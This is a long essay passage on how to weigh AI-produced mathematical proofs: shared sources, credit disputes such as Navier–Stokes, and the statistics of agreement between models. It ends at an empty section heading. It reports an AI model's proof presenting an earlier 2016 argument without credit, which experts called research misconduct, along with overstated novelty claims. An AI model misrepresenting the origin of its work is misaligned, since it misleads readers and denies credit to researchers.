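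*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) and *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) describe almost the same scheme. The key is a string of *n* letters, each I, X, Y or Z. X, Y and Z stand for the three Pauli measurements on a quantum bit, and I means that the bit is not measured. Together, the letters define one measurement on *n* quantum bits, with the result +1 or −1. To send a 0, Alice prepares a random state that is certain to give +1, and to send a 1, a random state that is certain to give −1. Anyone with the key can make the measurement and learn which bit she sent.

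The schemes differ only in which strings can serve as keys:

| | Ragavan | Ananth and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Possible keys | Every string except the one made only of I's | Every string that begins with X or Y |
| Number of keys | 4ⁿ − 1 | 4ⁿ / 2 |
| Upper limit on the chance that Bob and Charlie both succeed | ½ + ½√(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)) | ½ + 1/√(2ⁿ⁺¹) |
| The same limit for 20 quantum bits | 50.05% | 50.07% |

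Even the two limits are the same formula, ½ + ½√(2ⁿ/*K*), where *K* is the number of keys.

The proofs follow the same plan. Let *b* be the chance that Bob is right, *c* the chance that Charlie is right, and *d* the chance that their answers differ. The chance that both are right is

(*b* + *c* − *d*) / 2

This holds because *b* + *c* double-counts the cases where both are right and counts the cases where only one is right once. With a one-bit message, their answers differ exactly when only one is right, so subtracting *d* leaves twice the chance that both are right.

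Bob and Charlie therefore need to be right often and to disagree rarely. Suppose the attacker flips a coin to decide which of them receives the whole ciphertext. The recipient is always right and the other guesses, so *b* and *c* are both 3/4. But their answers differ half the time, and the chance that both are right is still 1/2.

Both proofs represent Bob's and Charlie's advantages over guessing as operators (the matrices of quantum theory) and show that the product of the two operators is tiny. Swapping the order of two Pauli strings either leaves their product unchanged or flips its sign. The two cases are almost equally common over all the keys, so most of the operators' product cancels.

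A tiny product does not by itself prove security, because the coin-flip attack makes *b* and *c* large together. Both proofs therefore insert a filter between the two operators that gives more weight to situations where Bob and Charlie rarely disagree. They expand the filter as a series and show that the filtered product is still small. Ragavan's filter is (*D* + *δ*)⁻¹, where *D* is the disagreement operator and *δ* is a small positive number. Ananth and Sahai write theirs in terms of agreement, with *t* in place of *δ*, but it can be rewritten in one line of algebra as *t*(*D* + *t*)⁻¹, which is Ragavan's filter multiplied by a constant.

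The arguments differ most clearly in how they show that the first product is tiny. Ragavan puts the signs for all pairs of strings into one large matrix and bounds its size. Ananth and Sahai use the fact that different Pauli strings are orthogonal (the equivalent of perpendicular for operators) and an inequality for operators that act on a shared system. The two teams later merged their papers, and the merged version gives both arguments as alternative proofs of one lemma.

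The similarity of the schemes may come from an earlier scheme by Anne Broadbent, Pierre Botteron and others, rather than from the model. Both are close to that scheme, and Ananth and Sahai credit their construction to it. Ragavan calls it very similar, but notes that it allowed only sets of strings in which every pair flips sign when swapped, which leaves far fewer keys.

A third team started from the same scheme. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026) write that they themselves thought of allowing other sets of strings, in work that began in May 2026. They studied the same set of keys as Ragavan, with some help from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, but proved only partial security. The wider set of keys looks like a natural next step, since people also thought of it.

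The similarity of the proofs is more suggestive, because the third team did not find this argument. Ragavan's first few rounds with the model gave only weak limits, each a constant above one half. He then pushed it towards simpler methods based on the size of matrices, and it completed the proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai instead used a harness that drew partly on a prompt OpenAI had published with an earlier proof, yet the model produced nearly the same argument. The model may tend to produce that argument, or the problem may have few easy proofs. Trying a model from another company could help to distinguish these explanations, but another run of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra would not.

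The two teams appear to have worked in isolation, but they used the same model, so their errors were not independent. Any weakness in the model could have affected both proofs. Botteron and colleagues report that earlier versions of some papers in the field tried to limit the attackers' success by averaging *b* and *c*. The coin-flip attack makes that average 3/4, so this method can never prove a limit near one half. If the model had been prone to this mistake, both teams might have received the same faulty argument.

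Checks of the proof gave better evidence that it is valid. Ragavan released a Lean version of the security proof, though GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code. Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026), in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*, reworked Ananth and Sahai's argument without AI tools and proved a slightly more general theorem, from which both teams' limits follow. They started from the existing proof, so this was not a reproduction, but three human specialists are less likely than a second copy of a language model to miss the same errors as the first copy.

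### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Nobody disputes that the two cryptography teams worked separately. But in September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had solved a much more famous problem independently of his work.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down, even under a smooth outside force. The simpler Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, and researchers often work on both sets of equations in parallel, according to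 Quanta Magazine.

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They extended a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, and used AI tools including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of versions C and D, which a group of about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours.

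Buckmaster was suspicious partly because he knew of almost nobody else who was approaching the problem through a smooth force, and he did not believe a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He had also put drafts of the work into Codex. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) recounts that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, the company told him the model did not "look up" user data, but did not immediately answer the question about training. Buckmaster did not accuse OpenAI of using the drafts, and said he did not know what its model had done.

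OpenAI says it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The two efforts were not fully isolated, since the rumours helped to start the second one. The rumours were also wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI says the rumour did not supply the direction. The company gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. It also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. That result differs from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after this proof. It gave the agents the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. These were substantial hints, but by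 OpenAI's account they came from its own agents.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned about the other steps later in the same call. The technology site TNW cautions that such claims come from one participant in private conversations and that OpenAI disputes his account.

OpenAI's position on the drafts changed. It said from the start that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, but it also conceded a small chance that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

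This denial covers the most important period, since Buckmaster dates the main breakthrough to 15 August. It does not cover prompts from earlier in the project, which had been going for most of a year, and it does not mention any prompts by Alpöge. Dates alone cannot settle the matter either, because OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August, nearly two weeks after the breakthrough, and switched its agents to a further trained version during the effort.

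The shared direction also has an innocent explanation. Versions C and D are part of the official problem, so OpenAI's agents would have looked at them anyway. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Several kinds of record could decide between these accounts:

- The full prompts, with times, would show whether anyone suggested a smooth force or a particular method before the agents found it. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts.
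- The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. An examiner could trace where each main idea first appeared and search for notation or phrases that occur only in the pair's drafts.
- The date of the cached internet copy and a log of the pages that agents opened would show what they could have looked up.
- Staff messages about the rumour would show what OpenAI knew about the pair's method, and when.
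- The training data, including anything derived from Codex sessions, would show whether the drafts had reached the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply dated copies for comparison.

OpenAI holds all of this material except the pair's drafts, and TNW concludes that the answer currently depends on believing the lab. Willison complains that it is unclear what companies mean when they say they use customers' data to "improve model performance". They might only count how often users reject an answer, or they might train on the text itself, and only training on the text could transmit a proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider question as whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

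The dispute is about credit and how much the model achieved by itself. It does not cast doubt on the theorem, because OpenAI also published a Lean proof.

### Common causes and earlier papers

Even if the records showed that nothing had leaked, the two Navier–Stokes efforts would still have OpenAI models in common. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked partly with GPT-5.6 Sol and used Astra, another OpenAI model, to audit their arguments. A weakness shared by the company's models could have affected both efforts.

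Models from different companies also have common causes of error, because their makers train them on much the same public web pages, textbooks and papers. If a popular textbook states a theorem but leaves out a necessary condition, several models may learn it that way and apply it where it does not hold. Isolating the models during the runs cannot prevent this, because they learned the error in training.

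A habitual mistake can also spread from one model to another, because a company may train a new model on an older model's solutions, and AI-written text on the web ends up in later training data. Outsiders can rarely trace this, since companies seldom disclose their training data in detail. They can only test the models on problems with known answers and measure how often the models get the same problems wrong.

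Earlier papers matter for originality as well as for errors, as two of Astra's ten results show. One is a better upper limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, published with a collaborator in 2016. OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller said that the omissions seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct.

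Suppose a second model had proved the same limit by the same argument, without access to Astra's proof. Both models could have learned the argument from Miller's 2016 paper, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the idea was new. Someone who did not know the paper might still conclude that the models had discovered it independently. If the 2016 argument had contained a mistake, both proofs could have repeated it.

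The other result is that a non-sofic group exists. A group is sofic if simpler, finite objects can approximate it in a certain way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues found that Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The combination was new, though, and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

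OpenAI first announced that nobody had made progress on the main result in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Fournier-Facio objected that the two papers contained such progress, and OpenAI has since changed the wording. He thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper itself, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. In the revised announcement, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness and says that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. A correct proof can still fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses.

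Thom later raised the possibility of a leak. 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report, says that Thom and his colleagues had used ChatGPT for months to discuss unpublished work on the problem. Thom thought that Astra's key steps closely matched the approach he and Gábor Kun were pursuing, which was not the one most specialists favoured. He asked OpenAI whether the conversations had entered the training data, or whether the model could have retrieved them while solving the problem. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, replied that this had not happened.

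The resemblance could come from the published papers or from the private conversations. A model from another company can help show which, because it could have learned from the papers but should not have had access to anyone's ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's Fable later proved that non-sofic groups exist, which suggests that the papers may have been enough. But this evidence is weak, because OpenAI's proof was already public by then. A proper test would have to show that Fable worked without web access or hints.

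Fournier-Facio traced where the ideas came from by reading the proof as he would "if a human had written it" and by knowing what others in the field had published. More reproductions would not have revealed this.

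## Same answer, same theorem or same proof

Reading two proofs for their ideas, as Fournier-Facio read Astra's, also shows how much they have in common. Two models that "agree" may share only a one-word answer, or they may have written nearly the same argument throughout. People who announce a reproduction often don't say which they found.

### What can coincide

The weakest form of agreement between two solutions is the same yes-or-no answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic later published its own. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Two models guessing at random whether the hypothesis is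 true would agree half the time, so a matching answer alone is weak evidence.

A matching number or formula is better evidence, because there are many wrong numbers and two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same one. Related mistakes can produce the same wrong number, as in the problem of finding the largest possible number of regions inside a circle when every pair of points on it is joined by a straight line. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Two models that assumed the doubling continues would both answer 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

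Agreement matters less for an explicit construction, because a checker can test each object directly. Two hypergraphs that both pass the test may be unrelated or may differ only in how their points are named, but neither one's validity depends on the other. A claim about all sizes, like the one in the hypergraph problem, still needs a proof.

Two proofs establish the same theorem only if they start from the same assumptions and reach the same conclusion. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. Either bound refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali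 have since posted simpler proofs that do not aim for the best bound, so they support the refutation more than they support OpenAI's exact bound. In general, agreement between two proofs supports only what follows from both theorems.

Proofs of the same theorem can also share a key lemma (an intermediate result that the rest of the proof depends on) or the whole argument. Sharing the whole argument is the fullest agreement possible, but it is not the best evidence that the theorem is true.

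### Why different proofs support a theorem more

If a long proof has a gap at step 12, a second proof that follows the same argument will probably have the gap too. A proof that takes another route may have no step like it, and would then prove the theorem unless it had a gap of its own.

Two leading mathematicians once tried to prove a true theorem by the same flawed method, and their agreement was no evidence that the method worked. In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had been pursuing the same idea, and both men deposited sealed papers with the Academy to protect their priority. Lamé had factorised Fermat's equation in an enlarged number system and assumed that numbers there break into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville questioned this assumption at once, and Ernst Kummer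 had already shown that it can fail. It also fails in the simpler system formed by adding √−5 to the whole numbers, where 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further.

A different proof can also make a theorem credible to people who cannot follow the original. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably notice if it is wrong. Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original argument. Irit Dinur later found a combinatorial proof, which Fortnow calls the most famous case of a better version appearing. Someone who has checked Dinur's proof can believe the theorem without reading the original papers, but anyone who uses a lemma from those papers still has to check that lemma.

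When two models write the same argument, it may be the natural route to the theorem, or the models may have learned it from a common source. The two proofs may also share a gap, since a natural argument can easily include a mistake that both models make. Rerunning the models shows how often each one produces the argument. Claude Mythos reached OpenAI's unit-distance argument only in some runs, so whether a single run matched OpenAI's proof would have depended on chance. A search of earlier papers can turn up a common source, but finding a shared gap requires checking the steps.

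### Different proofs with the same weak point

Two proofs can look different and still depend on the same lemma, so a mistake in that lemma invalidates both proofs. Notation can hide the overlap. In the two papers on unclonable encryption, for example, the filters look different, but a line of algebra shows that one is a multiple of the other.

Recent work on Landau–Siegel zeros shows how hard it can be to count independent proofs. Number theorists use L-functions to study primes, and a Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which one of these functions equals zero. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no such zeros exist. Mathematicians then posted one simpler version after another, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. Ben Green of Oxford obtained a version in conversation with Astra. Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk reworked Green's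 version with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and Barreto shortened the proof to three pages. Three of these proofs descend from Green's, so it would be a mistake to count them as four independent proofs. They are still useful because a reader can check three pages much more thoroughly than a long paper.

Stronger theorems also rule out Landau–Siegel zeros. The same OpenAI release contained a proof of one, the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In November Anthropic proved another, the full generalized Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros at inputs with real part ½. Work from two companies therefore leads to the same conclusion in three ways, though the three proofs may share ideas. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the start of Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis to 6 October, the day OpenAI released its proofs.

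To find out what two proofs share, one can list every lemma and outside theorem that each uses, and trace them back to textbook results. A shared textbook result is little cause for concern, because thousands of people have used it, but an error in a shared recent lemma would undermine both proofs, so a specialist can check that lemma separately. One can also look for a way to complete either proof without the lemma, so that the theorem no longer depends on it. For proofs in Lean, a program can extract the list, although two versions of one lemma may appear under different names.

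### The match on Ehrhart's conjecture

Alpöge thought that only one of Fable's five solutions to the Astra problems, the one to Ehrhart's volume conjecture, used essentially the same argument as Astra's. The conjecture is that a convex body (a shape without dents or holes) in *n* dimensions has a volume of at most (*n* + 1)ⁿ / *n*! if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.

In the plane, this limit is 3² / 2, or 4.5. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches it. Its base and height are both 3, its centre of mass is (0, 0), and no other grid point lies inside.

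Such a triangle may help explain why the models' arguments matched. A proof of the conjecture is a chain of inequalities, and each must be an equality for this triangle, because any slack would give a final bound above 4.5. The same holds for the corresponding bodies in higher dimensions. This requirement rules out many methods that would be good enough for a weaker bound. But a match for this reason adds little evidence for the theorem, since a gap in Astra's argument would probably be in Fable's as well.

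The other four problems left more freedom. Any two different groups of the right kind with the same algebra would refute Connes's rigidity conjecture. The problem on arithmetic circuits had no fixed target. Astra proved, among other things, that certain restricted circuits for the permanent need size of order *n*⁴ / log *n*, and a second model could improve on earlier work with a different bound. The closest vector problem is similar, because a proof can show that approximation is hard to within a larger or smaller factor. Different arguments on these problems may therefore prove different theorems. Anyone who wants to treat Fable's solutions as support for Astra's needs to compare the statements of the theorems first.

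### Two proofs that VP and VNP differ

The proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November, less than four hours apart, allow that comparison. Both concern the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* matrix, each is a sum of *n*! products, but the determinant has minus signs on half of them. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but nobody has found one for the permanent.

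Fortnow explains the problem in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and circuit size all grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so the two classes differ if the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

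| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum circuit size for the permanent | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))) |
| Additional type of circuit covered | None reported | Border circuits |
| Length of the paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Length of the Lean proof | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |

The symbol Ω means "at least some positive constant times". If that constant were 1, Anthropic's bound would be *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), and OpenAI's would be *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/4). The first would exceed *n*¹⁰ once log *n* passed 1,000, and the second once log *n* passed 10,000. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, which is all that Valiant's conjecture requires. Both are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

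For ordinary circuits, Anthropic's theorem is stronger than OpenAI's and implies it. OpenAI's paper also covers border circuits, which need only come arbitrarily close to the polynomial, but 新智元 points out that OpenAI's Lean proof leaves border circuits out. The two results therefore agree that ordinary circuits must be at least as large as OpenAI's bound. OpenAI's work does not confirm Anthropic's exponent of 4/3, which rests on Anthropic's own Lean proof. The agreement also doesn't cover border circuits, for which the only support is OpenAI's paper.

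According to Aaronson, both bounds hold over every field of characteristic other than 2. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the fractions. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, which makes the permanent equal to the determinant and therefore easy to compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is nevertheless titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field". The two statements are compatible because a different polynomial can separate the classes in characteristic 2. But it would be wrong to summarise the theorem as "the permanent is hard over every field", even if many models had proved the actual theorem.

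Experts have said less about how similar the arguments are. Fortnow describes only Anthropic's proof. It starts from a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that assigns numbers to algebraic objects to compare them in large quantities. The proof then splits into two cases. One uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows it has, and the other uses diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

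Aaronson had looked at both papers and thought the techniques "look similar", though he stressed how little he yet understood. He read both proofs as carrying out a difficult compression and ending with a diagonalization. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), a technical paper, supports this impression by citing work from both companies for using "spectral prices" to bound circuit size. The press accounts emphasize the differences more. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, while 新智元 describes them as separate routes.

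These descriptions are consistent if the proofs share a main tool and general plan but carry out the steps differently. The different exponents in their bounds suggest this, since identical calculations would have given the same exponent. If so, the two proofs are stronger evidence than two copies of one argument but weaker evidence than two unrelated proofs, and the spectral prices are the first place to look for a shared weak point. Lean has already checked both proofs for ordinary circuits, so their independence matters most for border circuits.

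The likeness may also come from a common source. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, whom 张 quotes from New Scientist, thought the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. If so, the models are unlikely to have found the finished method in an older paper. But Anthropic's paper lists an OpenAI manuscript among its hundred or more references. A reader could check where the paper cites the manuscript to learn whether it supplied the shared tool or only background. OpenAI says it had its own result by 6 November but has published no evidence of the date.

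### Agreement on the wrong question

Both proofs answer Valiant's question of whether VP and VNP differ, which people easily confuse with P versus NP. Fortnow explains that the answer does not settle P versus NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and questions about them can be much easier. Deciding whether a simple logical circuit ever outputs "true" can be as hard as any problem in NP, but a fast randomised test can decide whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. Further proofs that VP and VNP differ would therefore still leave P versus NP open.

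In that case the reader misreads a clear question, but the wording given to the models can also be wrong. Terence Tao, who with others keeps a wiki of AI work on Erdős's problems, has described how this happened with problem 124. The problem concerns sets of bases *d* for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of such bases. He posed the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a condition that made it hard. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, and it proved the easier version within hours.

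The loophole is the number 1. Every base has 1 as its zeroth power, so in the easier version the bases 3, 4 and 7 supply three separate 1s. The full list of powers begins

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49

Each number on the list is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. The three 1s make every total up to 3, adding the 3 extends this to 6, adding the 4 extends it to 10, and so on. The same holds for any permitted bases. If *x* is the next power on the list, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the earlier powers of all the bases together add up to at least *x* − 1. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of the required kind.

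The harder version leaves out the 1s, and can leave out further small powers, but requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, the list for bases 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. No sum gives 5 or 6, so the step-by-step argument cannot start, and a proof needs another idea.

If ten models had received the easier wording, all ten might have found this short proof, and Lean would have accepted each one. Ten different proofs would not have exposed the mistake in the problem's wording either, because the statement they proved was true. Only someone who compared the wording with Erdős's other paper, or wondered why an old problem had been so easy to solve, was likely to notice the mistake.

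A proof often shows which part of a problem's wording to check for a loophole. Here the proof depends entirely on the three 1s, so a mathematician can ask whether Erdős meant to allow them, then exclude them and give the models the revised problem. Epoch AI closed a similar loophole in advance by ruling out "isolated vertices", the points that belong to no group, in its hypergraph prompt. A mistranslation into Lean can create the same kind of loophole even when the original wording is sound.

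## How much agreement should raise confidence

Suppose two models, working separately, give the same answer to a correctly worded problem. How much their agreement should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often each model is right, how often both fail on the same problems, and how often their wrong answers match. Basic algebra is enough to combine these rates.

### Two models with independent errors

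If two models attempt the same 10,000 problems, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both will be right on about 3,600 problems (60% of 60%) and both will be wrong on about 1,600 (40% of 40%). On the other 4,800 or so, only one is right, so they disagree.

When two models are both wrong, they agree only if they give the same wrong answer, which happens with probability *c*. For open-ended answers, such as formulas, *c* might be 0.01, so the models would agree on 16 of the 1,600 problems that both get wrong. They would agree on 3,616 problems in total and be right on 3,600 of those, or 99.6%. For yes-or-no questions, only one wrong answer is possible, so *c* is 1. The models would then agree on 5,200 problems and be right on 69% of them.

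For two models that are each right with probability *a*, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

*a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²*c*)

Here *a*² is the chance that both are right, and (1 − *a*)²*c* is the chance that both are wrong in the same way.

Agreement on an intricate formula is stronger evidence than agreement that a proof is correct. Models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong formula, but any two that misjudge a proof will agree, because only one wrong verdict is possible.

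Laplace derived this formula in *De la Probabilité des Témoignages*, a chapter in the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, for two witnesses who name the same ticket from an urn of *n* tickets. A witness who lies picks one of the other *n* − 1 tickets at random, so the chance *c* that two lying witnesses agree is 1/(*n* − 1). An urn with 101 tickets gives *c* = 0.01, and an urn with two tickets, the yes-or-no case, gives *c* = 1. Laplace warned that agreement is much weaker evidence if lying witnesses could have heard each other. He also pointed out that witnesses are more likely to mistake the right ticket for one that resembles it. Mathematical mistakes often cluster in the same way, as with the tempting answer of 32 for the regions inside a circle, so *c* can be large even when there are infinitely many possible answers.

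Agreement also adds nothing unless each witness is better than a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a dispute about this. C. I. Lewis argued that each report needs at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses is convincing even if no single report deserves any belief. Later proofs favoured Lewis, under the usual definition of independence. In the urn, for example, someone who names one of the 101 tickets at random has a 1 in 101 chance of being right, and the formula gives the same chance when two such people agree. But agreement helps even if witnesses are only somewhat better than that. With *c* = 0.01, two models that are each right 10% of the time are right 55% of the time when they agree.

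There is some evidence that the range of possible answers matters in practice. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. In all six comparisons, agreement between runs was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA. AIME is a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, while GPQA is a set of graduate science questions with four options each. The subjects differ too, so the number of possible answers may not be the whole explanation.

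The 69% for yes-or-no questions is an average over both answers, and it can mislead if one answer is much more common. Mathematicians who worked on an open problem with ChatGPT reported that about 80% of its arguments were wrong, according to *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026). If two independent checkers, each right 60% of the time, examine 1,000 such arguments, both will accept 72 of the 200 good ones and 128 of the 800 bad ones. Only 36% of the arguments that both accept are therefore good.

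### When both models fail on the same problems

Models tend to fail on the same problems, if only because some problems are harder than others. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, both err with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for false claims that two models both accept. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the chance that both models fail if their errors are independent. The other term is the chance added by the error correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two models that fail on exactly the same problems. When *ρ* is 1 and both error rates are *p*, the formula gives *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

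If two models are each right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5, both err on 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of problems, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. Each model errs alone on 12%, so both are right on 48% instead of 36%. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28*c*), where *c* is the chance that the models give the same wrong answer when both err.

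| Error correlation | Wrong answers rarely coincide (*c* = 0.01) | Shared misconception (*c* = 0.5) | Yes-or-no answer (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 82% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 77% | 63% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 75% | 60% |

Even if two models always fail on the same problems, their agreement is still good evidence as long as they rarely give the same wrong answer. Their answers to those problems will usually differ, so the reader can tell that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the models share a misconception. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5. If they give the same wrong answer in half the cases where both fail, an answer they agree on is right only 77% of the time. On yes-or-no questions with perfectly correlated failures, the models always agree, so the second adds nothing to the 60% accuracy of the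 first.

A low error correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an open-ended answer that two models agree on. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accordingly split their measure into the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and the chance *c* that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

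Even if the correlation between two models' errors is unknown, the chance that both err is at most min(*p*₁, *p*₂), the error rate of the better model. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models err on 0.5% of claims, and disagreement exposes nine in ten of the better model's errors. At the maximum, both err on 5% of claims, and disagreement exposes none of the better model's errors.

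### What a panel's votes are worth

For larger panels there is a simple measure of how much correlation costs. Count each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0, and let *v* be the variance of one vote, which measures how much it scatters around its average. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*, so a larger panel is steadier. If every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds *ρv* to the variance of the total, and the variance of the average becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. An independent panel that was equally steady would have

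*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

members. This is the effective number of votes. At a correlation of 0.5, two models are worth 1.33 votes and ten are worth 1.82. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1/*ρ*, which is two votes here.

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

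The effective number of votes ignores whether two models make the same mistake, so it suits verdicts with few options. For open-ended answers, it is too low. Two models with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 votes, yet the table above gives 99.4% confidence in an answer they agree on when wrong answers rarely coincide.

### Liu's panel of four models

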